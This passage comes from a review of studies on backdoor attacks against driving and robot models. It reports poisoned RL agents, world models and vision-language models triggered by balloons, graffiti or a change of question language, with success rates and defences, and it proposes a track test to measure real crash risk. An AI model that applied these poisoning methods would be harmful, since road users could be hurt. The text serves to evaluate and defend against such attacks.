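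Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. The first smoothed the recorded vehicle paths, which might blur the trigger. This cut the failure rate from 100 percent to between 21 and 31 percent when the planted action was sudden braking, but the agent still failed every time when the action was a left turn. The second defence limited the influence of unusual training examples and added random noise to the training steps. It left the failure rate at 100 percent for both actions.

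This is strong evidence that a backdoor can survive the feedback of a closed loop, but it provides little evidence about backdoors in cars that steer from camera images. The agents received the car's heading, speed and information about nearby objects directly from the simulator, so they never had to recognise anything in an image. The failure rate also includes every run in which the car didn't reach its destination, whether it crashed or just stopped.

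### Outputs without driving

The attack on the world model in *BadDreamer* seems to work less often when the trigger, a delivery rider, is in view only briefly. When Shuai and colleagues included cases with the rider in only some of the four input frames, the share in which the rider vanished and the car's path kept going fell from 86.2 to 64.8 percent. A clean model made both errors in 5.7 percent of these cases.

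The team scored only predicted paths and did not measure collisions in a closed loop. A real car would have computed a new path a moment later, perhaps with a clearer view of the rider.

Two other studies scored only text output. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in general vision-language models and asked them for the safe action in a driving scene. The triggers were everyday objects such as a balloon or a football. On 100 photographs of people holding balloons, one model recommended sudden acceleration 92 percent of the time. The same model did so for 92 percent of 25 photographs with footballs and 65 percent of 25 with traffic cones.

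The model could recognise a real object in photographs taken at various distances, though it did worse in cluttered scenes. But it was asked about each photograph separately, so the study doesn't show whether it would repeat its answer as the car approached. A car would also need other software to turn the model's answers into movements. That software might reject an answer or follow it until the next one arrives. If the model answers only once every two seconds, a single wrong answer could last long enough to cause a crash.

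Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, triggered the backdoor by combining graffiti on a building with a question in a different language from the training questions. They call their target DriveVLM, but it is a small model, with 235 or 769 million weights, that answers questions about traffic scenes. They counted an attack as successful if the planted text appeared in the answer, so the study didn't test driving.

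The combined trigger worked in 86.7 percent of cases on the smaller model and 90 percent on the larger one, averaged over three amounts of poisoning. Graffiti alone worked in 30 and 11.7 percent, and the change of language alone in 85 and 95 percent. The weak graffiti result is the relevant one for a roadside attack, because a stranger can paint a wall but usually can't change the language in which a car's software prompts its model. Every success rate before averaging is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests that the team used only about 20 triggered test cases.

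### Evidence from robot arms

Robot arms offer some indirect evidence about vision-language-action models in a closed loop. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, poisoned 1 percent of the demonstrations used to adapt four such models. The attack was meant to make the arm abandon its instructed task when the trigger object was present, pick up that object and put it on a plate.

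In simulation, the arm completed the attacker's task in 78.2 percent of runs on average. A physical arm did so in 46 of 80 runs after training with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones per task. It failed the original task in 72 of the 80 runs with the trigger and in 32 of 80 without it.

The 1 percent figure applies to an attacker who also controlled how the model was trained. The strongest earlier method averaged only 15.5 percent with the same amount of poisoned data. A labeler or data supplier who couldn't influence the training would probably get a result closer to that.

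With two earlier methods, the arm nearly always moved towards the trigger object, but after lifting it, the arm often failed to release it or place it stably on the plate. Starting a wrong movement was therefore much easier than completing a planned sequence, and an attacker who only wants a car to leave its lane may need just one wrong movement. However, the arm worked slowly, in a small indoor scene where the trigger could stay in view, and the experiment gives no success rate for a steering network at road speed.

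### What a track test would have to record

The studies differ in what they counted as a success, and few of those outcomes were crashes.

| Study | What moved | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Two real vehicles | Rotation of lanes in images; one reported collision with trees |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small robot car | Lane departures, with run counts |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated car | Failed journeys, including crashes |
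| Shuai and colleagues | Nothing | Predicted paths |
| Ni and colleagues | Nothing | Text answers |
| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Text answers |
| Huang and colleagues | Robot arm | Completed and failed tasks |

None of these studies tested a camera-based end-to-end steering network in a full-size car. The closest closed-loop result for such a network is the simulator run in which Liu and colleagues' billboard sent a car off the track.

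A decisive test would be to put a harmless version of a backdoor into a steering network and let the network steer a full-size car past the trigger on a wide, empty track, with a safety driver. A trial in shadow mode, like the one Einride plans, could not replace this test, because the truck would not follow the model's paths.

For every camera image, the team should record the distance to the trigger, the network's output, the command the controller sent to the wheels and the car's true position in the lane. The position should come from a separate instrument, because a backdoored camera network can't be trusted to measure its own error. These records would show whether an attack failed because the network missed the trigger, the controller smoothed out the network's output, or the network corrected the course on later images.

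The test also needs a clean copy of the network and runs without the trigger. If $p$ is the share of runs in which the car leaves its lane, the effect of the backdoor is

$$\bigl(p_{\text{backdoored, trigger}}-p_{\text{backdoored, none}}\bigr)-\bigl(p_{\text{clean, trigger}}-p_{\text{clean, none}}\bigr).$$

The first bracket is 92 − 7 = 85 percentage points in Zhang and colleagues' sticker runs, but the runs provide no figures for the second. If mud on the road also made a clean detector leave the lane 20 points more often, the backdoor itself would account for only 65 of the 85 points.

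The team should repeat the runs at several speeds, in different light and with the trigger in different positions, and decide in advance how far the car may drift. It should test first with any runtime guard off, because a guard that catches every departure would hide a working backdoor, and then with the guard on. If the car stayed in its lane in all 300 runs under one set of conditions, the $3/n$ rule would put the departure rate under those conditions below about 1 percent. A different trigger would need new runs.
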